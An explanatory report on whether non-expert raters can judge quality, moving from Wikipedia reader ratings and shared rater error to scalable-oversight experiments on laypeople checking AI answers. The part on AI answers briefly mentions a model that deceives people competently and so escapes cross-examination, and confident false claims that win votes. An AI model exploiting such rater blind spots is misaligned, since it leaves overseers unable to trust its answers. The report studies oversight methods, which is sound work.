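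Hyland found that articles with higher ratings were more likely to be Good or Featured, so readers and editors seem to value some of the same things. But length could account for part of this relationship. Good and Featured Articles tend to be long, so even readers who simply gave longer articles more stars would tend to favour the ones editors had promoted. Comparing promoted articles with others of the same length would show how much of the relationship remains. Hyland acknowledged that the analysis might have an endogeneity problem, meaning that the ratings and the grades may share causes.

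Asking for four scores also doesn't guarantee four separate judgments. A reader who likes an article's writing may mark it as trustworthy without checking the footnotes. If every pair of scores correlated at 0.6, one general impression could account for (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4, or 70%, of the variation in the four scores. Some of that overlap would reflect real quality, because people who are careful with sources are often careful writers too.

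Ratings that show a pattern across hundreds of thousands of articles can also reveal little about any one of them. Articles received about three responses on average, and most received fewer because popular pages attracted far more than their share. Suppose one reader's score typically differs by 1.2 stars from the average that a very large number of readers would give. The mean of three such scores will typically be off by 1.2/√3, or 0.7 stars, which is enough to make a middling article look good on a five-star scale.

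Rare grades are especially hard to predict from such data. Hyland built a classifier that roughly identified Featured Articles from readers' ratings and a few other facts, but it produced many false positives. At the time, only 3,599 articles were Featured, or 0.09% of the total. A hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly picked out 5% of the rest would list about 3,200 Featured Articles and 200,000 others, so less than 2% of its list would be Featured.

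More ratings don't necessarily solve the problem. The article on Jimmy Wales was among the most popular, and it averaged 1.1 stars on a scale that starts at one, so nearly everybody must have chosen the minimum. Presumably many of them were rating Wales himself or joining in a joke, and another thousand such ratings would not have shown whether the article was accurate.

### Readers' comments

From December 2011 the Foundation tested a version that invited readers to write comments. A comment can be more useful than a star rating because it can tell an editor what is wrong, but someone has to read it. The ed17 (2013) reported in *Article Feedback tool faces community resistance* that readers were submitting an average of 4,100 posts a day while the tool was on a tenth of the articles, and that editors had processed fewer than 10% of them. The Foundation expected over 30,000 a day if it extended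 the tool to the whole site.

According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Article feedback/Version 5/Report*, editors on the English, French and German Wikipedias marked an average of 12% of posts as useful and 17% as inappropriate, and decided that 46% needed no action. Readers left 672,000 comments on the English site, and editors never reviewed 560,000 of them.

The 12% figure partly reflects how many comments editors read. On English Wikipedia, they featured or resolved 65,000 comments, which is about 10% of all comments but more than half of those reviewed. Editors probably looked for promising comments first, so the true share of useful comments is likely between these two figures.

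The Foundation had tried to measure that share directly. It recruited 18 editors and had two of them independently judge each comment in a sample. In the discussion under The ed17's article, a Foundation researcher reported that 39% of the comments were useful according to both editors and 66% according to at least one. One editor who looked closely at about 200 comments from another sample put the figure nearer 10%. The Foundation's judges had all recently handled more than ten comments, and they may have been more patient with readers than other editors.

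In 27% of cases in the same figures, one experienced editor considered a comment useful and the other did not. Each editor on average called about half of the comments useful, so they would have disagreed about half the time if they had judged at random. They agreed more often than that, but even people who knew Wikipedia well had no settled idea of which reader comments were useful.

In February 2013 about 175 editors voted on the tool, and 63% opposed using it widely. The Foundation removed it from the English and French sites on 3 March 2014. In the Foundation's surveys, 70% of respondents, mostly readers, had said they liked it. Readers could leave a comment in seconds, but a far smaller number of editors had to work out whether each complaint was justified.

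### The cues that lay raters use

The stars and comments reveal little about how readers reached their verdicts. To study this, Yaari, Baruchson-Arbib and Bar-Ilan (2011), in *Information quality assessment of community generated content*, asked 64 students to think aloud. Each student examined five Hebrew Wikipedia articles and their revision histories, chose the best and the worst, and explained the choice. One article was Featured, three had labels marking them for expansion, cleanup or rewriting, and one had no label. Half the students saw the labels. The sessions lasted 58 minutes on average, about fourteen times as long as the median rating in Kittur and colleagues' second experiment.

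Fewer than half of the students picked the Featured Article as the best of the five, according to The Signpost. That is a weak result, though it may still be better than the 20% expected from random guessing. Three students called the Featured Article the worst. One complained that it had no pictures to explain an abstract concept, and the other two found it too advanced and detailed.

These are fair complaints from readers, even though editors had considered the article excellent. Grades partly reflect convention. Jemielniak and Wilamowski compared Good and Featured Articles on the eight largest Wikipedias and found large differences in length and in the use of images, references and links. A reader who disagrees with one Wikipedia's editors might agree with another's, so a reader who disagrees with a grade isn't always mistaken.

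The students relied mainly on features they could see without knowing the subject. They often mentioned the amount of information, the external links and their own satisfaction with the content. Some treated a large number of edits as a sign of quality because many people had checked the article, while others thought it showed that the article was unstable or disputed. Yaari and colleagues concluded that quality is subjective. Averaging the ratings would largely cancel out the errors if half of the raters rewarded a long edit history and half penalised it, but it would not remove a bias towards longer articles that nearly all of them shared.

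Simple cues can work well in ordinary conditions. In *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Wikis' Content*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, Yaari applied measurable features that the students had found helpful to 2,224 articles. These features could separate low-quality articles from high-quality ones. The automatic quality score works for similar reasons, so a poor article padded with headings and references may get high ratings from both lay raters and the model, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the article was good.

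The labels had a similar effect. Students who could see them chose the Featured Article considerably more often, but did not acknowledge that the labels had influenced them. If 80 of 100 people rate an article highly after seeing a label that marks it as excellent, some of those ratings repeat the editors' verdict, so they aren't 80 separate opinions. This could also have affected the Article Feedback Tool, since English Wikipedia displays a small star on its Featured Articles. Asking raters whether the labels influenced them is not enough, so anyone who wants to know what lay raters can tell for themselves has to hide the labels.

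### Averaging and shared error

Pooling means combining many people's judgments into one, usually by averaging scores or counting votes. It works because raters make different mistakes. If one person is too harsh on an article and another is too generous, the average will be closer to the right answer than at least one of the two scores. Pooling a large group's judgments helps less when its members make similar mistakes.

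A rater's error is the difference between the score they give an article and the score it deserves. Suppose each rater's errors have variance s², where s is the typical size of an error, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r across articles. If r is 0, knowing that one rater has overrated an article doesn't help predict whether another has, while if r is 1, the two always make the same error.

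The sum of n raters' errors has n variance terms, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of their average:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The second part, (1 − r)/n, shrinks as the group grows, while r stays where it is. This leftover is shared error, and no number of similar raters can remove it. The table gives the error variance as a multiple of s²:

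| Number of raters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.232 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.505 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A correlation of just 0.2 between raters makes a big difference to the accuracy of their pooled ratings. Twenty-five such raters are about as accurate as four or five independent ones (1/0.232 ≈ 4.3), and even a million would be less accurate than six independent ones.

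If one reader's rating is typically off by 1.2 stars, the average of 25 readers will be off by about 0.24 stars when their errors are independent, and by 0.58 when their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Adding another thousand readers with the same correlation will only reduce the 0.58 to about 0.54. The 1.2 and 0.2 are illustrative, since nobody measured the readers' errors, but with correlated errors a site could collect millions of ratings and still misjudge many articles.

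Once there are a couple of dozen raters, finding people whose errors are less correlated usually helps more than adding people. With a correlation of 0.2, going from 25 raters to 50 reduces the variance of their average rating from 0.232s² to 0.216s². Keeping 25 raters but lowering the correlation to 0.1 reduces it to 0.136s².

The formula assumes that all raters are equally accurate, so it understates what a good group can do if an organiser can identify the best raters and give their ratings more weight. It also covers only errors that vary from one article to another. If everyone gives every article one star too many, the scores will all be too high but the ranking will be right. The damaging errors are those that affect some articles more than others, such as overrating long ones.

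Agreement between raters can't show how much error they share, because two people will agree whether they both know a claim is false or both believe it because of the same confident sentence. To estimate r, a researcher needs to know the right answer for at least a sample of articles. For Wikipedia, this usually means paying subject experts to check them, which none of these studies did. Administrators' scores and editors' grades are useful standards, but editors and readers may both be too impressed by length and references. If so, comparing the two groups will make shared error look like accuracy.

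### Majority votes

Votes follow the same logic. Suppose 25 people independently judge whether a statement is true, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that a majority, at least 13 of them, is right is about 85%. With 101 voters, it is about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this effect in 1785.

If each person has only a 40% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the same calculation gives the majority about a 15% chance of being right with 25 voters and 2% with 101. Voting makes mistakes more likely when individuals do worse than chance, which can happen when something misleads them, such as a false claim that is well written and has a footnote.

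An overall accuracy rate can hide this. Suppose half of the statements are easy, so that each rater is right 80% of the time, and the other half are misleading, so that each is right 40% of the time. Individual raters are then right 60% of the time overall, as in the first example. But a majority vote of 25 raters will be right on almost all of the easy statements and about 15% of the misleading ones, or about 58% overall, which is slightly worse than the individual raters' average.

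These raters vote independently on each statement, but across statements their errors are correlated because the same statements mislead everybody. An organiser who knows only that the average rater is right 60% of the time can't tell whether errors are correlated in this way. The same is true of crowd votes on AI answers. Testing raters on a few statements of each kind would be more informative than testing them on many easy ones.

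### Politically mixed groups

Choosing raters who are likely to make different mistakes can reduce shared error. Suppose liberal raters tend to score an article about a liberal politician one star too high, and conservative raters one star too low. The average rating from 50 liberals will be off by about a star, while the average from 25 liberals and 25 conservatives will be close to right. But mixing raters this way only helps with mistakes that depend on politics. It won't help if the article gives the wrong year for an election and none of the 50 raters remembers the right one.

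The best-known evidence on political diversity in Wikipedia concerns people who write articles together. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) analysed about 224,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor's politics from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative), estimating the score from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. They measured the polarisation of an article's editors by the variance of their scores, and used an automatic model to estimate the article's quality.

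More polarised groups had better articles. In the researchers' model, a one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science. The model held constant the article's length, the number of edits and editors, the editors' average experience, and how far the group leaned to one side overall.

The factor of 19 is for a one-unit difference in variance, which covers the whole possible range, from a group whose members all have the same score to one split evenly between −1 and +1. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A difference of that size multiplies the odds by 19^0.04, or about 1.12, which would raise an article's chance of having a higher grade from 20% to 22%. For social issues and science, the odds would rise by only 2% to 3%. The association may be real,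 but it is modest for the groups that usually edit Wikipedia.

The measure of politics is also rough. Shi and colleagues surveyed 500 editors and got 118 replies, but could use only 28 to compare editors' scores with the party they identified with, and the correlation was 0.35. They also assigned scores near 0 to people who had added little political text, so a high variance requires some heavy contributors as well as disagreement. Part of the benefit may come from having several committed writers, whatever their politics. The controls for experience and number of edits would not fully remove this effect.

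Another problem is that the automatic score can't measure neutrality, the quality that political balance seems most likely to improve. When editors disagree, each side may demand citations from the other, which can raise the score whether or not the article becomes fairer. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the editors chose their own collaborators, so people willing to work with opponents may simply be better at collaborating.

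Their analysis of the talk pages suggests how disagreement might help. The most polarised third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, but used a vocabulary about 23% more varied. Polarised groups also debated more, were less abusive and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies, especially those on neutrality and original research. One editor recalled a bitter dispute on a page related to homosexuality but thought it had left the article "in a better state". Editors described worse conflicts when one person challenged a like-minded group, and some of these ended in bans.

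The policies seem to matter because they give opponents something to appeal to besides their own opinions. James Evans, one of the researchers, says in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that communities with weak rules risk shorter conversations and lower quality. Arazy, Nov and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from 96 Wikipedia articles. Groups whose members thought differently produced better articles because they argued about the content, but too much conflict harmed the result. Groups also needed people to handle administration as well as people to write.

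Raters usually don't debate like this. They score a text alone, and a computer averages the scores. An editor who finds a claim biased can produce a better source and change a colleague's mind, but a rater can only move the average by a fraction of a point. If the benefit of mixed groups comes from debate, averaging the scores of liberals and conservatives will capture only part of it. Averaging should still cancel some opposing biases, but Shi and colleagues' results don't show how much.

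Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, wants to bring back public ratings with safeguards for diversity. In *Let the public rate articles*, he argues that the ratings should come from outside the editor community, that each person should have one vote, and that votes from people endorsed by other trusted users might count for more. He also suggests borrowing from Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches a correction to a post only when users who have often disagreed in the past agree on it.

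The identity rules would deal with organised campaigns and repeat voting, which the old tool did little to prevent. Requiring agreement between opponents should also block many verdicts that only one side believes. It would help less with an article on an obscure enzyme, where people of every political view may be equally unable to tell whether the text is right. Sanger's endorsements could help there if they identified biochemists, but readers who know no biochemistry may endorse whoever writes most convincingly.

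## Non-experts as judges of AI answers

Someone who judges an AI's answer can question the AI, ask for its evidence and look things up. Researchers have tested whether this helps people catch mistakes in subjects they don't know. In several experiments people did better with an AI than without one, but no better than if they had accepted everything it told them.

### Sandwiching

To check whether laypeople have judged an AI's answers correctly, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed and tried out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The design is called sandwiching because the AI does better at the chosen task than a typical layperson but worse than a specialist.

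The laypeople try to get reliable answers out of the AI. They can use any method they like, but they can't consult the specialists or anything the specialists have written. When the laypeople are satisfied, the specialists mark the results. If the laypeople have failed, the researchers change the method and try again.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has read more medical research than any doctor, but it has also read outdated studies and uninformed posts on social media. The experiment tests whether a group of people with no medical training can get only sound advice from it. Their position resembles that of everyone who may one day have to supervise an AI that knows more than any expert, except that in the experiment a doctor can point out the mistakes afterwards. The goal is a method that works the first time, since nobody could check the answers of an AI that outperforms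 every specialist.

Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, ran a simplified version. They used multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the specialists, and participants could chat with the AI but not retrain it. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The other used questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the AI to find the relevant passages. The AI was an early chatbot, far weaker than current ones.

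| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the AI, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the AI beat its best score by about ten points on both tasks. On the exam questions, participants said they asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or put each option to the AI as a separate true-or-false question and looked for inconsistencies. On the stories, they said they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the text for it. They could check the quotation in seconds without reading the whole story.

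The experiment was small, with five participants and 100 questions per condition on each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant on each task because that person had beaten the AI without its help. Dropping them fits the design, which requires people who know less than the AI, but it also removes the people the AI was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor could not, though their accuracy hardly improved from the first half to the second.

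Participants were also overconfident. When their pooled vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to question them.

### What the participants already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, proposed a less encouraging explanation for some of these gains. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy would do better than either the people or the AI alone, even if nobody could tell when the AI was wrong.

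A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose participants knew the answers to 43% of the MMLU questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would get 43% + (57% × ¼), or about 57%, which is what they scored alone. Now suppose they accepted the AI's answer instead of guessing, and it was right 57% of the time:

43% + (57% × 57%) ≈ 75%

This is almost exactly what people scored with the AI. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the actual score, so participants there probably did something more, such as checking the quotations.

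The close match for MMLU is partly luck, because questions that are hard for people are probably harder than average for the AI too, and people often half-know an answer. But the calculation shows that a gain of this size doesn't require any skill at evaluating what the AI writes.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the original chat records. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. If cross-examining the AI had produced the right answers, longer conversations should have helped.

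This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people talk longer about questions they find difficult and would get more of those wrong anyway. Recchia and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show that the questioning was useless.

The explanation matters because the strategy becomes less useful as AI improves. If the AI in the calculation were right 95% of the time, the same participants would raise the score to only about 97%, assuming they knew some things the AI didn't. If the AI knew everything they knew, they would not raise the score at all.

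### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on four subjects that few of them would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered one two-option question on each subject, first alone and then again after chatting with a GPT-3.5 model. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and they chose each person's four questions so that the model had answered three of them correctly.

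Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after the chat. The second score was significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with its original answer. The published figures imply that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had originally got right and 38% of those it had got wrong.

In 72 cases, a participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. The participants in those 40 cases showed some skill at questioning an AI. But looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives people competently.

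Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the chat. This made them less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis of the model's errors in advance, so that result needs to be replicated.

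The second experiment gave people a better chance. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, could search the web for about 20 minutes but not use other AI systems, and then gave their verdict. The instructions described the AI as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

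Participants averaged 74%. Half of them also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research, and this group averaged 73%. In total, participants spent around 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

The suggested questions may have been poor. Specialists who reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers thought only about 40% would lead a layperson in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, the suggestions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, perhaps because they took up time. Among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers and could stop their research early, the suggestions made no difference.

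Recchia and colleagues found that, despite the bonus, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a participant might read a page-long legal argument, confirm that a rule it cites exists, and become more confident in the conclusion, even though the argument applied the rule incorrectly.

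But misleading web pages could also explain some of the increase. A question that GPT-4 gets wrong may also mislead a person with a search engine, whether or not the person has seen GPT-4's answer. Ten other people did the task without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The people who had seen the AI's answers mostly scored within a few points of 75%.

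The comparison group had only ten people, so this is just a hint, but it is plausible that the AI's answers helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern two simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Laypeople and experts rating the same outputs

All of these questions had a known right answer, but many AI outputs can't be checked against one, so researchers compare laypeople's ratings with those of experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed ratings that other researchers had published in 2021. Sixteen AI systems had each summarised the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

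The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07). Paid raters of Wikipedia articles had come much closer to administrators' scores, but that study covered only 14 articles, so the difference between the studies doesn't prove that summaries are harder to rate.

Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so random clicking can't explain the result. The workers were responding to something in common, and part of it was the news story. Which article a summary came from accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in their scores, while the system that wrote the summary accounted for only about 1%, roughly what chance would produce. In the experts' scores, the system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation.

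A developer who used the crowd's scores to choose the best system would therefore have learned almost nothing. Checking whether the raters agreed would not have revealed the problem, because the average of the five crowdworkers' scores was about as statistically reliable as the average of the experts' scores.

The reason the groups differed is unclear. The experts rated each summary twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated each summary once, on their own. This probably made the experts agree more with each other, but it less obviously explains why they had almost no agreement with the crowd. The crowd's scores had a correlation of less than 0.1 with summary length, so the crowdworkers weren't just rewarding long summaries. Narayanan shows that the groups were not interchangeable, but does not show that the experts were right.

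The difference also affects how developers test AI judges, the models that grade other models' answers. Narayanan had a language model score the same summaries, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's. A developer could therefore call the same judge fairly good after comparing it with the experts, or useless after comparing it with the crowd. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) finds that two AI judges agreed with experts much more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance. It probably uses the same ratings, so it is not independent confirmation.

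### When experts disagree

Expert ratings are a less reliable standard for harder material. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-generated research reports, with five experts judging each of ten pairs. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently recognises it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

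p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58

This gives p = 0.7. Even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only 70% of the time, and a layperson who was right 60% of the time would agree with that expert 54% of the time. Comparing laypeople with one expert each would make a large difference in ability look small, so researchers should use the combined verdict of several experts. The 0.7 is very approximate because the study included only 50 judgments.

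Agreement was higher in other settings. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so it agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other. The experts agreed least about whether an idea was sound, which is probably what a developer most wants to know.

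In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two clinically trained raters agreed closely about how well replies soothed the user (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less about how well they reframed the problem (0.69). Experts' agreement varies with the question as well as the field, so a layperson who disagrees with an expert about whether an idea is sound may be less mistaken than one who disagrees about a question on which nearly all experts agree.

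### Giving non-experts a marking guide

Laypeople may do better if specialists tell them what to look for. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested this on 48 biology answers written by an older language model. Biologists had prepared a marking guide for each question, listing 1 to 22 things a good answer should contain. Three research assistants with at most an introductory college course in biology graded all 48 answers in about four hours, or five minutes per answer. The report compared their grades with the average grade from three biologists with doctorates.

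The three non-experts' grades were off by an average of 19% of the scale. GPT-4.1, using the same guide, was off by about 13%. The difference shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant in the most conservative analysis, which adjusted for differences between individual graders. That result is hard to interpret because each grader was either a person or the AI, so the adjustment can also remove part of the difference between people and the AI. Three people are also too few to represent non-experts in general.

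Dev and colleagues ran a similar test with 141 essays by school students, which three administrative assistants graded after some training. The AI's average error was 3 points lower than the assistants', a statistically significant difference. The test provides little evidence about judging AI outputs, though, because students wrote the essays and most school essays can be understood without specialist knowledge.

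The biology test gives some reason for optimism about non-experts, because an error of 19% is not bad for people who had barely studied the subject. Much of their accuracy was due to the marking guide, which turned some expert judgments into claims they could check. Someone who can't design an experiment may still be able to see whether an answer includes a particular step. The guide can't help much with mistakes that its writers didn't anticipate. Once a good guide exists, Dev and colleagues estimate that an AI can apply it for less than a thousandth of the cost.

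### Public voting sites

Public voting sites let any visitor judge AI answers without a marking guide. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, with ratings similar to those of chess players. A model that wins 55% of its contests against another gets a rating about 35 points higher, since 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35.

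If two models were equally accurate but voters chose the one with longer answers 55% of the time, the ranking would put that model 35 points ahead. More votes wouldn't close the gap, because preferring longer answers is an error the voters share.

Since 2024, the site's operators have published rankings that adjust for length and formatting. The adjustment estimates how often each model would win if both answers were equally long and had similar headings, lists and bold text. This is useful, but it can also discount real differences in quality, because a longer answer may deserve to win for containing more information. It also can't correct for false claims that persuade voters by sounding confident.

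Choosing their own questions gives voters one advantage over paid raters. A programmer who asks for help with her own code can run both answers and see which one works. But someone who asks about a rash may know no more about dermatology than a paid rater, and that person's vote counts as much as the programmer's.

### Showing raters evidence

Help from an AI doesn't reliably make people better judges. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together usually helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

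Results with AI-written criticism have been similar. Jain and colleagues recount that CriticGPT, a model that points out faults in other models' outputs, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the kind of help matters. They used the 280 statements their fact-checking AI was least confident about, on which it was right only 60.5% of the time. Groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's work. Some saw only its search results, and some also saw quotations from the web pages it had found. Others saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence level. One group saw a case for "accurate" and a case for "inaccurate".

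Only the search results with quotations significantly improved average accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. Opposing arguments made no difference, possibly because raters ignored them.

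The evidence may have worked because it saved people the search but left the decision to them. A rater who reads "The bridge opened in 1932" next to a quotation that gives the date as 1934 can immediately see that the dates conflict. If the AI has already explained why the two dates are compatible, the rater may stop thinking about the conflict.

This benefit didn't last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, their unaided accuracy on the full set of statements had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, though less able raters may also have stopped taking part, as bad editors do on Wikipedia. On the difficult statements, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate than working without help. A developer therefore can't test a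 form of assistance once and assume it will keep working.

### Sending people only some of the cases

If people are worse than the AI overall but better on certain cases, a developer can send them only those cases. Jain and colleagues identified such cases by running their AI 50 times on each statement and using the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as the AI's confidence. If 45 runs gave the same verdict, the AI's confidence was 90%, and the developer would keep that verdict. If only 30 did, its confidence was 60%, and the statement would go to human raters.

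They sent people the statements on which confidence was 62% or lower, which were 280 of the 1,918. The raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with the AI's 60.5%. In whole statements, the results were roughly:

| | Statements | Correct, AI alone | Correct, with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| AI unsure | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

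The gain of about 1.6 points is the share of cases that people received (14.6%) multiplied by their advantage on those cases (10.8 points). If they had rated every case, their majority vote would have been right only 80.6% of the time, seven points below the AI.

The gain was larger when raters saw the AI's search results and quotations. Their majority vote on the 280 statements was then right 84.5% of the time, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%. But if a better AI got 75% of the same statements right, sending them to unaided raters who were still right 71.3% of the time would lower total accuracy by about half a percentage point.

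The 1.6-point gain may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best on the same statements. But a range of cutoffs produced some gain, so the benefit probably isn't just a result of that choice.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried routing on a much wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. More than 420 laypeople and GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, answered 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-finding, the reading of long texts and the detection of deception. On the questions kept for the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority of people were right 49.9% of the time. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone that could easily be due to chance.

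People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy further, to about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. For deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Routing by confidence only works if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was.

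People also came closest to the AI on deception. On one set of 60 items, people got 50 right and the AI got 49. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI at noticing technical threats. Developers might therefore get better results by routing items by type of problem rather than by the AI's confidence, though 60 items are too few to show how much this would help.

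Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of assistance on the items the AI was least sure about. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17 points on items the AI had got right but by only 5 points on items it had got wrong, and the 5-point increase was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement seems to have come from people adopting the AI's correct answers.

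In the other, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and sent people those it was unsure of. This added 25 points on questions about long stories but produced no correct answers on the deception items. For example, the question might be whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening. The model split up the gardening advice and sent people no questions about the suspicious behaviour. If people can't tell whether the smaller questions cover the original one, correct answers to all of them may be useless. The subset had only 122 test items across eight sources, so the sizes of the gains and losses are very uncertain.

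### Asking specialists to rule answers out

All of these methods use laypeople. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, instead use specialists who each know only part of the subject. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but can often be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin and colleagues show how to measure an AI's accuracy from many such judgments, even if no single person could answer the questions.

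Suppose each patient has four possible diagnoses, and a different specialist covers each one. For every patient, the researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the diagnosis that specialist covers is correct. In about 250 of 1,000 cases, the specialist will say yes, which identifies the correct diagnosis. In the other 750, the specialist rules out one diagnosis, leaving three.

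The researchers then count how often the AI chose a diagnosis that a specialist had ruled out. If the specialists make no mistakes, they never rule out a correct answer. In each case, the specialist has ruled out one of the three wrong options at random, so a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being caught. The AI's true error rate is therefore three times the rate at which it chooses ruled-out diagnoses. If it chose a ruled-out diagnosis in 75 of the 750 cases, or 10%, its error rate is about 30% and its accuracy about 70%.

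With K options, the same reasoning gives:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of cases in which the AI chose the ruled-out option)

Each of these judgments contains less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. With K options and an AI accuracy of A, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many judgments as full answers to reach the same precision. At 70% accuracy, that is 3.9 times as many with four options and 12.4 times as many with ten. The method may still be worthwhile if heart specialists are easy to find and nobody can give the full answer.

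Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions and found that it could measure accuracy without a complete answer key. They also used its accuracy estimates as feedback for a program that searches for better AI agent designs, and the agents' performance improved.

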